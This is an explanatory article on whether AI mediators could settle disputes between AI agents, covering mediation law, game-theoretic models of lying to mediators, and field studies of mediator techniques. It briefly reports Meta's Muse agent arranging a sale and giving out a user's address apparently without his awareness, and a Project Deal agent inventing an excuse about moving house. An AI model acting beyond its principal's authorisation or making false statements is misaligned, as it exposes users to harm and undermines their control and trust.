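# Can AI mediators settle disputes between AI agents? The evidence from human mediation

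## What mediation is and what AI agents may dispute

In mediation, a third party helps two sides in a dispute talk to each other but cannot impose an outcome. The dispute ends only if both sides accept the same terms. People use mediation for divorces, dismissals, unpaid invoices and wars.

AI agents, which are AI systems that act for people or companies, now buy, sell and negotiate. Some of their deals will lead to disputes, many of them too small to justify a human mediator's fee. An AI could mediate these instead. Most of what researchers know about mediation comes from disputes between humans, so predicting whether an AI could settle disputes between AI agents depends largely on how much of that knowledge applies to them.

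### Mediation and its neighbours

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model statutes that countries can adopt. Its Model Law on commercial mediation defines mediation as a process in which parties ask a third person, who has no authority to impose a solution, to help them reach an amicable settlement (UNCITRAL, 2018).

Mediation differs from negotiation, which involves no third person, and from arbitration, in which the third person hears the dispute and can impose a binding decision. Conciliation is mostly another name for mediation. Some writers separate the two, but UNCITRAL used "conciliation" in the 2002 version of its model law and changed the term to "mediation" in 2018 without intending to change the substance.

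Mediators cannot force anyone to settle, so they can only influence what the parties know, what they propose and how they judge the terms. Any party can leave at any point before the parties conclude a settlement, which is then binding and enforceable under the Model Law. The Model Law also bars a mediator from later serving as arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise, probably because few people would confide in someone who may end up judging them.

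Mediation can come close to arbitration, as in a case described in *AI Mediation*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. A landlord wanted $550,000 over a terminated lease, and the guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. When talks stalled, the human mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. Without revealing it, he asked both sides whether they would accept it if they couldn't agree on their own. They said yes, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. This was mediation because both sides chose the final figure. If they had failed to agree, ChatGPT's figure would have bound them, and the process would have been arbitration in effect.

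### Agents that already make deals

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for its personal agents ("dots"). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before each purchase the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The approval records what the user allowed the agent to buy. Users keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, and sellers keep control of returns. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

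The record of a user's approval matters in disputes because it is evidence against one possible objection, that the agent had no permission. That evidence will be weaker once users approve a monthly budget instead of a particular purchase.

Meta's agent Muse ran into that problem within weeks of its launch in September 2026. A user, Matt Robb, let it handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots Robb posted, Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb realising anyone was coming. Meta opened an investigation. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authority Robb had already given.

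### A refund for a faulty dataset

In an invented dispute between two companies, the buyer's agent pays the seller's agent $10,000 for a dataset of 200,000 labelled product photographs. In the listing, the seller called the labels "cleaned". After delivery, the buyer's agent checks a sample, reports that 12 per cent of the labels are wrong and demands a full refund. The seller's agent offers $2,000.

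The two sides may disagree about the facts. For example, the sample may have been unrepresentative, which someone can find out by checking more labels. They may also disagree about what the terms mean, and checking labels won't establish whether "cleaned" promises an error rate below 12 per cent or only that somebody went over the labels once. Even if they agree on both points, they may differ on the amount owed, since a dataset with 88 per cent good labels is worth something. Or the seller may object that its agent had no authority to sell this dataset, or to promise clean labels, and then they disagree about whether a deal exists at all. A dispute can contain all four disagreements, and a mediator who treats one about authority as one about the amount will not resolve it.

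Suppose the buyer would accept a refund as low as $4,000, because pursuing the claim by other means would bring in about that much after costs. This is the buyer's reservation point, the worst terms it would still accept. Suppose the seller would pay up to $6,000 to settle. Any refund between $4,000 and $6,000 leaves both better off than an impasse, the end of talks without a settlement.

The talks can still fail because each party knows only its own reservation point. If the seller knew that the buyer would accept $4,000, it would offer no more than that, so the buyer has reason to hide its limit and ask for far more. The seller likewise has reason to claim that it can offer no more than $2,000. If both hold out for a better split, they can miss a deal that both would have accepted.

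The joint gains are the total value that a settlement creates for both parties, compared here with an impasse. If the parties negotiate only a refund, the joint gains are $2,000 for any amount in the range, because every extra dollar for the buyer is a dollar less for the seller. Corrected labels could be a second issue. The seller can produce them for $500, and the buyer would value them at $3,000, so including them adds $2,500 and brings the joint gains to $4,500. With a refund of $2,500 plus the corrected labels, for instance, the buyer ends up $1,500 ahead of its reservation point and the seller $3,000 ahead. Researchers use the term "integrative potential" for the room a dispute leaves to trade issues that the parties value differently.

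It can also determine whether a deal is possible. If the two limits were swapped, so that the buyer needed at least $6,000 and the seller would pay at most $4,000, no refund alone would satisfy both. If the deal also included the corrected labels, any refund between $3,000 and $3,500 would work for both.

### What a mediator does with this

The mediator can meet the parties together or separately. A private meeting with one party is called a caucus. Under the Model Law, the mediator may pass on the substance of what a party discloses unless that party made confidentiality a condition. UNCITRAL (2021) adds in its later Notes on Mediation, a guide for practitioners, that the mediator should tell the other side that a private meeting is taking place, and that fair treatment does not require equal time with each party.

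In the refund case, a caucus could let the mediator learn that a deal is possible when neither party knows it. If the buyer's agent privately says it would accept as little as $4,000, and the seller's agent says it would pay up to $6,000, any refund between those amounts falls within both stated limits. Either agent might misreport its limit, though, which is a standard problem in game theory.

Mediators differ in how hard they push. A facilitative mediator helps the parties reach their own solution, largely by eliciting, which means asking each party what solutions it proposes and how they would work for it. Such a mediator might ask what the buyer needs the photographs for, which might bring up the corrected labels. An evaluative mediator gives an opinion on the merits or recommends terms, for example that "cleaned" is hard to reconcile with 12 per cent errors and that $5,000 looks about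 right. Pressing means urging a party to concede or accept, as when the mediator tells the seller's agent that $2,000 is not serious and that it should raise its offer now. One mediator may do all of this in an afternoon, and field researchers have compared which of these actions are associated with settlement.

Official guidance allows mediators to suggest terms but does not require them to. In the Notes, UNCITRAL accepts that mediators apply "varying degrees of influence" and says they may recommend terms if the parties request it. The Model Law lets the mediator make proposals at any stage, without being asked.

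### Four measures of success

Studies of mediation measure success in different ways. In *Workplace Mediation*, Bollen and Euwema (2013) review research on disputes at work using a model that separates short-term from long-term outcomes. The short-term outcomes are whether the parties reached agreement and how satisfied they were with the process, the outcome and the mediator. The long-term outcomes are compliance with the agreement and changes in the relationship. The evidence on these outcomes can be thin, as Bollen and Euwema found only thirteen empirical articles from 1992 to 2012 that met their criteria.

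The settlement rate, the share of disputes that end in a settlement, is the easiest measure to count, but it can overstate or understate a mediation's success. If the parties to the refund dispute settle on $5,000 and never discover the corrected labels, the case counts as a success even though they lose more than half of the possible joint gains. If no terms would suit both parties, an impasse is the right result, yet it counts as a failure. A mediator who gets a settlement anyway has talked at least one party into something worse than walking away. Failed talks can also have some value because, as UNCITRAL points out in the Notes, parties may leave with a better understanding of the issues and fewer unrealistic expectations.

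Joint gains are a better measure of what a settlement is worth, but the model that Bollen and Euwema use understandably leaves them out. To calculate them, a researcher must know what every term is worth to every party. Researchers set those values themselves in laboratory games, but outsiders can rarely get them in a real dispute.

The parties' view of the process is easier to collect, by survey, but it may not match what they actually got. The clearest warning for AI comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market with no mediator. In it, 69 Anthropic employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and the agents traded with one another. In the run with real goods, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets with simulated sales, in which it randomly assigned each participant a stronger or a weaker model. Across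 all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. It sold one broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading spare belongings, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason for concern about judging AI mediators by satisfaction surveys.

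The fourth measure is whether the settlement lasts. UNCITRAL notes that parties generally comply with settlements without being forced. But a seller can promise corrected labels within a week and then deliver labels with 9 per cent errors, which restarts a dispute that had counted as settled on every short-term measure.

### Who can accept a settlement

An AI mediator could work in three quite different settings, and the power to accept a settlement sits in a different place in each.

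When people are the parties and only the mediator is an AI, the people accept a settlement themselves or authorize their lawyers to accept it. According to the Program on Negotiation, most current tools assist a trained human mediator rather than replace one. Human representatives often have limited powers as well. A board or an insurer may need to approve the terms, and UNCITRAL advises a party in that position to disclose the limit at the outset.

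In the refund case, the agents act for different principals. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who bears the result. Software is not a legal person, so a binding settlement binds the principals, and an agent can accept one only as far as its principal has authorised it to. An agent has no authority to settle alone if the user must approve each transaction, as in ChatGPT Wallet. In Project Deal, agents had full authority and never went back to their owners for consent, though Anthropic does not recommend this for real use. A principal could also set a threshold, such as letting the agent accept any refund of $4,000 or more but requiring it to ask about anything lower. UNCITRAL's advice about disclosing limits on authority suits agents well, but the threshold itself is a reservation point, and an agent that reveals it gives away its principal's bargaining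 position.

The law is unsettled on what happens when an agent exceeds its authority. Under the Model Law's rules for international settlements, a court may refuse to enforce an agreement if a party was under some incapacity or if the agreement is void under the law that governs it. The text does not address software that exceeds its instructions, and the rules exclude consumer purchases. Anthropic's researchers wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

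Agents of the same organisation can also have disputes. A company's purchasing agent may try to keep a faulty dataset because it was cheap, while the agent that trains the company's image software rejects it. The company is the principal of both agents, so it bears the whole result. It can let the agents settle between themselves, overrule their settlement, or decide the matter itself, so an impasse causes little more than delay. The company cares mainly about the agents' joint gains and hardly at all about how those gains are divided between them. If it gives a third AI the power to decide, that AI is an arbitrator or a manager. Workplace mediation is only a loose human counterpart, because employees in a dispute have pay, careers and pride at stake, and two agents of one firm have nothing comparable unless someone writes it into their instructions.

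### Which human findings might carry over

Human parties have emotions, reputations and legal standing, and mediators make use of all three. Bollen and Euwema write that workplace conflicts often involve intense emotions, which any lasting solution has to take into account. If mediation works mainly by calming angry people, it may do little for two agents. This is not certain, because language models learn from human writing and reproduce its conventions. One agent in Project Deal excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place.

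It is also harder to say whose reputation is at stake when an agent deceives a mediator. A lawyer who does so may face the same mediator again. An agent may keep no memory from one dispute to the next, in which case only its principal or the company that built the model has a reputation to lose. Agents also lack the legal standing of a human party, who can sign a settlement and be held responsible for breaking it. An agent can at most commit someone else to a settlement.

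Other findings depend on the structure of bargaining, not on the people doing it. The buyer of the dataset has reason to conceal its $4,000 limit whether a person or a program negotiates for it, and the corrected labels are worth $3,000 to it either way. Results that depend only on hidden limits and issues of unequal value are the most likely to apply to agents, and game theorists derived many of them without assuming anything about feelings.

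## Game theory: what a mediator can add between strategic parties

A smaller refund dispute, over a $100 batch of labelled photographs, makes the sums easier. The lowest refund the buyer would accept is either $40 or $70, depending on what it would cost to pursue the claim elsewhere. The most the seller would pay is either $50 or $80. Each party knows its own limit but knows only that the other's two possible limits are equally likely. Some refund would suit both parties in three of the four combinations. The exception is when the buyer needs at least $70 and the seller will pay no more than $50.

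As in the larger dispute, each party has reason to hide its limit from the other. It can also gain by lying about that limit to a mediator in private.

### Lying to the mediator

Suppose the mediator asks for each party's limit in a caucus. If the reported limits overlap, it recommends the refund halfway between them, and otherwise it ends the talks. Honest reports would lead to these refunds:

| | Seller's maximum is $50 | Seller's maximum is $80 |
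|---|---|---|
| Buyer's minimum is $40 | $45 | $60 |
| Buyer's minimum is $70 | no settlement | $75 |

A buyer whose minimum is $40, and who expects the seller to be honest, gets a refund of either $45 or $60 if it reports $40. Those refunds are equally likely and are $5 and $20 above its minimum, so its expected surplus is $12.50. If it reports $70 instead, it gets nothing from a seller with a $50 maximum, but a seller with an $80 maximum pays $75, which is $35 above the buyer's true minimum. That happens half the time, so lying raises the buyer's expected surplus to $17.50. A seller whose maximum is $80 gains just as much by reporting $50.

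When both of these flexible parties lie, they report $70 and $50 and the mediator ends the talks, although both would have accepted any refund between $40 and $80. They won't lie every time, because a party who is sure that the other is lying does better by telling the truth. If the seller always reports $50, the buyer can get $45 by admitting to $40 and nothing by claiming $70. An equilibrium is a state in which neither party gains by changing only its own behaviour. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each flexible party lies half the time. About 44 per cent of disputes then settle, compared with 75 per cent when all parties report honestly.

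The refund dispute has the same structure as an example in the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). In that example, a flexible seller expects to gain $30 by being honest and $45 by lying when the mediator splits the difference. Myerson then asks whether another rule could remove the incentive to lie. In the refund dispute, the mediator can do this by recommending $50, $60 and $70 instead of $45, $60 and $75. The flexible buyer then expects to gain $15 whether it is honest or lies, so it no longer has a reason to lie. This rule gives a flexible party the whole gain whenever the other party is firm, meaning that the other party has the tougher of its two possible limits.

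In Myerson's sale, where more money is at stake between two flexible parties, even that isn't enough. The best his mediator can do is let one in six possible deals between a flexible and a firm party fail. If every such deal went through, a flexible party would gain by posing as firm, so the mediator has to give up some good deals to get honest reports.

The parties must also report separately. Under the $50, $60 and $70 rule, a flexible buyer who knows that the seller has reported $80 gets $20 above its minimum by being honest and $30 by claiming $70. So if one party's limit leaks, the other has a reason to lie again. *Lying in negotiations*, a forum post, makes the more general claim that a party can exploit any rule for dividing the gains if it knows the other's true preferences and can lie about its own.

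### A mediator who only carries messages

The two agents could apply the $50, $60 and $70 rule without a mediator by announcing their limits at the same moment. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove a similar result for a large class of disputes. They write about countries on the brink of war, but war in their model is just what each side gets if talks fail.

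In Fey and Ramsay's introductory example, war would cost country 2 either a little or a lot, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 makes one demand. Country 2 would accept a modest demand either way, but a larger one only if war would cost it a lot. With the example's figures, the larger demand gives country 1 a better result on average, so country 1 makes that demand and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war.

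Suppose a mediator asks country 2 about its costs. If the mediator passes the answer on and country 1 believes it, country 2 will claim low costs even if its costs are high, because that gets it the modest demand. If the mediator keeps the answer private, country 2 can safely be honest, but country 1 learns nothing and takes the same risk as before.

The general theorem is that the parties can reach the same equilibrium outcomes by talking directly as they can through a mediator. It holds for any bargaining procedure, any number of private or public messages, and a mediator with any bias or none. Fey and Ramsay assume that each side's secret is its own cost of war, which does not affect what the other side would get from fighting. Their mediator has no information of its own and cannot check what it hears. It can recommend terms, but it cannot impose them, punish anyone or offer a reward.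 Each side gets a final chance to reject the terms and fight before any settlement.

Mediation allows everything that direct talk allows, because the parties can always ignore the mediator. To prove that direct talk also allows everything mediation allows, Fey and Ramsay start from any equilibrium with a mediator and reduce it to a rule that turns the parties' secrets into recommendations, possibly using chance. The parties can run that rule themselves. Each announces its secret and, at the same moment, a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to pick the recommendation. Neither side can control the result, because the remainder is random as long as one of the numbers is. If either side then departs from the recommendation, both reject the deal. Neither side gains by lying, because it gained nothing by lying to the mediator, or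 by departing from the recommendation, because that only leads to war.

A go-between is therefore redundant in principle, but the theorem covers only which outcomes are possible, not which one the parties will reach. The direct version works only if both sides know the script and each expects the other to walk away after any departure from it. Hostile parties might never find that script, and a mediator could help by proposing a procedure. Fanning (2019) notes in *Mediation in reputational bargaining* that bargaining over time with secrets on both sides has so many equilibria that it is hard to say what mediation should be compared with. Fey and Ramsay also accept that some governments cannot be seen talking to each other. Before the Oslo accords, Norway gave Israel and the Palestinians cover for talks that Israeli politics would have made difficult to hold openly.

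Fey and Ramsay tested their result on data from 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. The political scientist William Dixon had already used these data to show that mediated disputes were more likely to be settled peacefully. But his category of mediation combined go-betweens with arbitrators and third parties who brought the sides together for talks. Fey and Ramsay separated out the go-betweens who acted before any third party had done fact-finding, and compared different phases of the same dispute. The remaining interventions in Dixon's category roughly doubled the odds that a dispute ended. The go-betweens raised the odds by almost half, but this increase was not statistically significant.

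This is weak support for the theorem. The estimate for go-betweens is compatible with anything from a 40 per cent fall in the odds to more than a tripling, and the doubling found for the other group lies well inside that range. The data therefore can't show that go-betweens achieve less than the other group, let alone that they achieve nothing.

Fey and Ramsay also cite a laboratory simulation of a border crisis with 212 students, in which some pairs had a mediator who could relay messages but could not see either side's payoffs. Those pairs reached agreement more often than pairs without a mediator, which does not fit the theorem well. But their results were no better, and may have been slightly worse.

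### A mediator who filters what it passes on

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator with equally little power can prevent some wars that direct talks cannot. In its model, each side's strength is secret and decides who wins.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) later tested the method in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, and their figures make it easiest to follow. Two parties dispute $100, and fighting destroys $30 of it. If they fight, equally strong parties get $35 each, while a strong party facing a weak one gets the whole $70. Each party has a 50% chance of being strong, and only that party knows whether it is. If someone simply proposes an equal split of $50 each, a strong party refuses, because fighting would bring it $52.50 on average.

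The mediator asks both parties in private how strong they are and follows a plan that it has announced in advance:

- If both report weakness, it recommends $50 each.
- If one reports strength, it recommends $70 for that party five times out of eight, and $50 each otherwise.
- If both report strength, it recommends $50 each half the time. The other half it quits, and they fight.

When the mediator proposes $50 each, a strong party can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Under the mediator's plan, the chance that the opponent is strong is four in seven, which makes a fight worth exactly $50 on average, so the party may as well accept. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would fight for $70. Because the mediator might quit, a weak party has nothing to gain by lying, and expects $43.75 whether it tells the truth or pretends to be strong.

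Under this plan, 87.5 per cent of disputes end peacefully. With the same figures, at most 80 per cent do under the simple forms of direct talk that Hörner and colleagues examined. They also prove that their mediator prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who could impose terms. The mediator's advantage over direct talk disappears when strong parties are rarer, for instance one in three, because a strong party offered $50 would then be too confident of facing a weak opponent.

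Hörner and colleagues explain in a footnote why their result differs from Fey and Ramsay's. In Fey and Ramsay's model, learning the other side's secret doesn't change what a party would get from a fight, so it would still accept any terms it would have accepted before. The parties therefore lose nothing by announcing their secrets openly, and the proof holds. In *Mediation and Peace*, the opponent's secret determines what a fight is worth. A strong party that learns its opponent is weak wants to fight, so a mediator can help by withholding that information.

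Both kinds of secret can occur in the refund dispute. The buyer's cost of pursuing its claim matters to the seller only because it shows how little the buyer would accept. But if the seller's own quality checks also found that 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, the buyer would probably win before an arbitrator, which changes what both sides can expect if they fail to settle. A mediator who filters can help when the parties hold secret evidence about the merits. If they are only hiding their costs or budgets, Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies.

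The filter has not worked well in practice so far. Casella and colleagues had 144 participants play the game with a computer mediator whose plan they could see throughout. When strong and weak parties were equally common, the share of weak players who admitted being weak rose from 31 per cent in direct talks to 57 per cent with the mediator, as the theory predicts. But only 55 per cent of the mediated disputes ended peacefully, compared with 57 per cent of those with direct talks.

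The plan falls short partly because it leaves a strong party exactly indifferent between accepting $50 and fighting. A strong party should therefore fight if it suspects that even a few weak players are posing as strong, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the $50 offers. A less finely balanced plan might do better, but the fine balance can't be the whole explanation. Casella and colleagues also ran a version with fewer strong players, in which the mediator's plan hid nothing, and the rate of peace was still well below what the theory predicted.

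A mediator's advice can also fail because the parties don't trust the mediator. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux found that a neutral mediator's recommendation did not systematically raise agreement. Their preliminary results suggest that it helped those who trusted the mediator, though trusting people may reach agreement more easily anyway.

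### Information from outside

Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't cover a mediator who knows something the parties don't. Their example is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither side would gain from a war.

This works for facts an outsider can find out, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory, but not for a leader's resolve or a company's patience. In the refund dispute, the mediator could check a thousand labels itself to estimate the error rate. It still wouldn't know the smallest refund the buyer would accept. But that minimum depends partly on how a claim would fare, so a reliable error rate should bring the two sides' expectations closer together.

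Fey and Ramsay report similar evidence from Burcu Savun, who predicted a chance of success of about 40 per cent for well-informed mediators and 1.4 per cent for those with no information. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, which also give it influence over them, so the gap probably isn't due to information alone.

The parties must also believe what the mediator tells them. A mediator that only wants a settlement has a reason to tell each side that the other is tougher than it really is. For this reason, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that some bias can make a mediator more credible.

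### A commitment to withhold

In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator has to quit in some cases where a deal is still possible. They conclude that a mediator that can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk. Keeping that commitment would be hard for a human mediator, who may know after two caucuses that a deal is possible.

Fanning finds a similar need in a model where the parties can hold out over time. Some never concede, and the others pretend for a while to be just as stubborn. The veteran American mediator John Dunlop described a common technique for such standoffs, in which the mediator asks each side in private whether it would accept a compromise and announces the deal only if both say yes. Each side can then say yes without looking weak if the other refuses.

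In Fanning's model, the technique fails if the mediator carries it out perfectly. A party that said yes and hears no announcement knows that the other side said no and is probably stubborn, so it becomes more willing to give in completely. The other side can foresee this, so it has a reason to say no even when it finds the compromise acceptable. The technique can help if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted, because a party that hears nothing is then less sure that the other side refused. Fanning concludes that mediators should not have incentives to reach early agreements. An AI mediator that earns a fee for each settlement would have that incentive.

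Fanning also finds that mediation is more useful when a compromise is worth more to the parties than an even gamble between getting their way and giving in. This is true of cautious parties and of disputes with several issues, where each side can keep what it values most, as with the refund and the corrected labels.

### Improving a deal after the parties have made it

Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis at Harvard, suggested bringing in a third party after the two sides have settled. They show it their deal and privately tell it what they care about. It then looks for a deal that is better for both. Its proposal, called a post-settlement settlement, replaces the first deal only if both sides accept it.

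In the $10,000 dataset dispute, suppose the parties have settled on a $5,000 refund without discussing corrected labels, which would cost the seller $500 and are worth $3,000 to the buyer. The third party could propose a $3,250 refund plus corrected labels, which would leave each side $1,250 better off than under the first deal.

By this point, secrets have lost much of their bargaining value. The buyer had reason to hide the $4,000 minimum when the alternative was an impasse, but both sides now know that the alternative is a $5,000 refund. And if they try to improve on that refund and fail, they keep what they already had.

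The parties can still gain by lying about the new issue. If the buyer says that corrected labels are worth only $1,000 to it, a third party who splits the gain evenly will propose a refund of $4,250, which gives the buyer a gain of $2,250 and the seller only $250. The method protects the first settlement from such lies but doesn't prevent them. Parties who know that a second round is coming may also fight harder over the first, because that deal becomes their fallback. The method can't help parties who never reach a first deal. A 2026 experiment tested an AI as the third party.

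### Which assumptions fit software agents

A program's commitment to withhold information or to quit is easier to believe than a person's. The mediator's operator can publish the rule, run it as ordinary code and let both principals inspect it before their agents report anything. A language model that improvises can't guarantee that it will follow the rule, so it might collect the reports and leave the decision to the code. But commitment is not sufficient. Casella and colleagues' computer mediator was perfectly committed to its rule, and peace still didn't become more frequent.

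Software agents can also do more through direct talk than diplomats can. Two agents could exchange sealed reports and random numbers in a second, whereas few diplomats would settle a border by adding up random numbers. Agents don't need a neutral venue or political cover either. So when only costs are secret, a mediator is probably even less useful to agents than to governments.

The threat to quit may be weaker between agents. In their plans, Myerson and Hörner and colleagues assume that failed mediation ends the dispute, or at least that the parties lose something by reopening it. If two agents can start again a moment later, one that falsely claimed to be firm has lost almost nothing and can try a more modest lie. Someone, perhaps the operator of the marketplace where they trade, would have to limit the number of attempts or impose a wait.

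The plans also require everyone to know how likely a party is to be strong. The mediator in the laboratory game recommends $70 five times out of eight because exactly half of the parties are strong. Agents for two companies that have never dealt with each other have no such figure, though a marketplace with records of thousands of similar refunds could estimate one. The theory also assumes that an agent knows its own principal's limit, which may not be true.

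Fey and Ramsay's assumption that a mediator cannot verify a limit fits people better than software. An agent's limit may be written in its instructions, and the principal could allow the mediator to read them. A human mediator has no such way to check a negotiator's limit. But a principal who expects the inspection can write a limit of $70 into the instructions when they would accept $40. The agent then honestly reports a false limit, and the mediator still cannot verify the real one.

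Two agents of the same company have the least reason to lie, but only if the company instructs them to pursue their joint gains. If the company scores each agent on its own department's budget, the agent with a $40 minimum again gains by reporting $70.

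## Field studies: which mediator actions go with settlement

Field researchers study real mediations, whereas game theorists work out what a mediator could achieve between parties who reason well. The field researchers sit in on sessions or question the people who took part, then compare what the mediator did with whether the dispute settled. If an action reliably made people more likely to settle, it would be an obvious one for an AI mediator to copy.

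In 2013 the American Bar Association, a professional body for US lawyers, set up a task force to look for mediator actions that go with settlement. Its *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies. None of the seven categories of mediator action it covered had the same effect in every study.

### Forty-seven studies, counted

The studies span four decades and cover divorces, neighbours' quarrels, lawsuits, wage bargaining and international conflicts. Five used simulated disputes. The mediator and the parties met in person in all 47 studies, so the review has no evidence on mediation by text, which an AI would most likely use.

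Wissler looked at three kinds of result: settlement and related outcomes, such as whether anyone later went back to court; the disputants' relationship and their opinion of the mediation; and their lawyers' opinion of it, which few studies measured. The table below shows how many studies reported each effect on settlement and related outcomes. It splits three of the seven categories into narrower actions. A study appears in more than one column if its results differed between measures or groups of cases.

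| Mediator action | Less settlement | No effect | More settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing or directing the parties | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Giving views: recommending particular terms | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Giving views: suggesting options | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Giving views: evaluating the case | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Eliciting the parties' own solutions | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Feelings: addressing emotions and relationships | 2 | 4 | 4 |
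| Feelings: controlling hostility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Process: building trust, empathy, praise | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Process: structuring the agenda | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Process: other, such as summarising | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Caucuses before mediation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Caucuses during mediation | 1 | 7 | 3 |

These counts of studies don't measure how large any effect was. Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?*, explain that the task force gave every study equal weight because it lacked the resources to judge each one's methods. Wissler's earlier study, *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases*, used questionnaires from 1,730 cases in nine Ohio courts, but it counts the same here as a study of 62 cases. Small studies can easily miss a real effect and so end up in the "no effect" column. Some entries under "more settlement" come from researchers who reported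 no test of statistical significance.

Differences in sample size don't fully explain why the studies disagree. Hensler compared four courts in which some mediators told the parties what they thought the case was worth. After such an assessment, settlement was more likely in one court, less likely in another, and no more or less likely in the other two. Wissler and Weiner advise mediators to be wary of anyone who claims that "the research" shows a technique is best practice.

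### Pressing and recommending

Pressing has been studied more than most other mediator actions, but the findings conflict, partly because researchers compared it with different things. James Wall, a management professor at the University of Missouri, and his colleagues published two overlapping studies of civil lawsuits. In these studies, cases settled less often when mediators pushed the parties hard to change their positions than when mediators analysed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, but more often than when mediators offered no assessment at all. Among the mediators who pressed, those who had told the parties at the start that they would do so had the highest settlement rate.

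Which actions go with settlement also seems to depend on the state of the dispute. Across several kinds of mediation, Lim and Carnevale found that pressing the parties went with more settlement when they were very hostile and with less when they weren't. In labour disputes, Hiltrop found that a mediator's threat to quit went with more settlements when hostility was high, but with fewer when the two sides' positions were already close. Labour mediators used the threat to get talks moving, whereas in Hörner and colleagues' model its purpose is to keep the parties' reports honest.

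Pressing has a clearer effect on what disputants think of the mediation. In six studies, pressing or criticism went with a worse opinion of the mediator, the process or the outcome, at least on some measures. The only favourable result came from a simulated quarrel between roommates, with mediators who had about four hours of training. In Maryland child custody cases, mediators who directed parents more, for example by backing one parent's ideas or criticising a parent's behaviour, did not get settlements more often. Their cases also had more hostile court motions afterwards.

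Recommending particular terms has a better record, as no study found that it made settlement less likely. One version is the mediator's proposal, in which the mediator names terms and each side answers in private. It is much like the technique John Dunlop described. Klerman and Klerman studied a single mediator and found that cases with such a proposal settled more often. But this mediator made no proposal when the sides were very far apart, so some of the difference may be because the cases with proposals were easier to settle.

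Wissler reports that cases in the Ohio courts were more likely to settle when mediators recommended a settlement, but the parties felt more pressured and thought the process less fair. Cases were also more likely to settle when mediators evaluated the merits for the parties, who thought the process fairer and felt no extra pressure. The distinction between recommending and evaluating isn't clear, though, because parties also felt more pressured when mediators expressed their views of the case instead of keeping them private.

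### Eliciting the parties' own solutions

Eliciting has the most consistently favorable results of any action in the review. Four of the five studies found that it was associated with more settlement, and none found that it was associated with less. Three studies also measured disputants' views, which either improved or did not change.

In community mediation of disputes such as those between neighbours, Zubek and colleagues found more settlements when mediators challenged the parties to come up with new ideas or posed problems for them to solve. The parties in those cases also jointly achieved more of their goals. This fits the idea that eliciting uncovers trades, such as the one for corrected labels, but none of the studies shows that this is why it works.

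In the Maryland custody cases, eliciting went with more settlements and more consent orders (agreements that a court adopts as its own order). Parents were also more likely to say they could make decisions together about their children. Six months later, the researchers found no difference in what parents reported.

There are only five studies, and three of the four favourable results have limitations. Two come from companion studies in Maryland that grouped mediators' remarks in much the same way, so they are not fully independent. The third comes from a divorce study with no significance tests. The one study without a favourable result looked at labour disputes and found that testing proposals on the parties made no difference.

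The review's findings on feelings are less clear. Kressel and colleagues found that divorce mediators who looked into the sources of a conflict got more settlements than those who concentrated on reaching a deal. Slaikeu and colleagues, also in divorce cases, found fewer settlements when mediators spent more time on disclosing feelings. In the Maryland custody cases, mediators who reflected parents' emotions and interests back to them got fewer agreements, but those agreements fitted each family better.

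Building trust and structuring the agenda mostly went with more settlement or made no difference. In Hiltrop's labour data, however, settlement was less likely when mediators asked the parties for their bottom lines or grouped issues into packages, although in theory both should help. It was more likely when mediators separated issues to get a partial deal. Mediators may ask for bottom lines mainly when everything else has failed, so the lower settlement rate may reflect how difficult those disputes already were.

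### Private meetings before and during mediation

In the field, how much a caucus helps depends on when the mediator holds it and what for.

Swaab and Brett studied caucuses held before mediation in family and labour disputes, and Swaab later studied them in employment disputes. When mediators used these early meetings to build trust, more cases settled and the parties were in less conflict afterwards. When mediators used them to get the parties to accept proposals, fewer employment disputes settled. In the earlier study, this approach went with more settlement in family disputes and less in labour disputes, so the combined settlement rate didn't change. The mediators themselves rated how much conflict remained, and they may have rated it too low in cases where they thought they had won the parties' trust.

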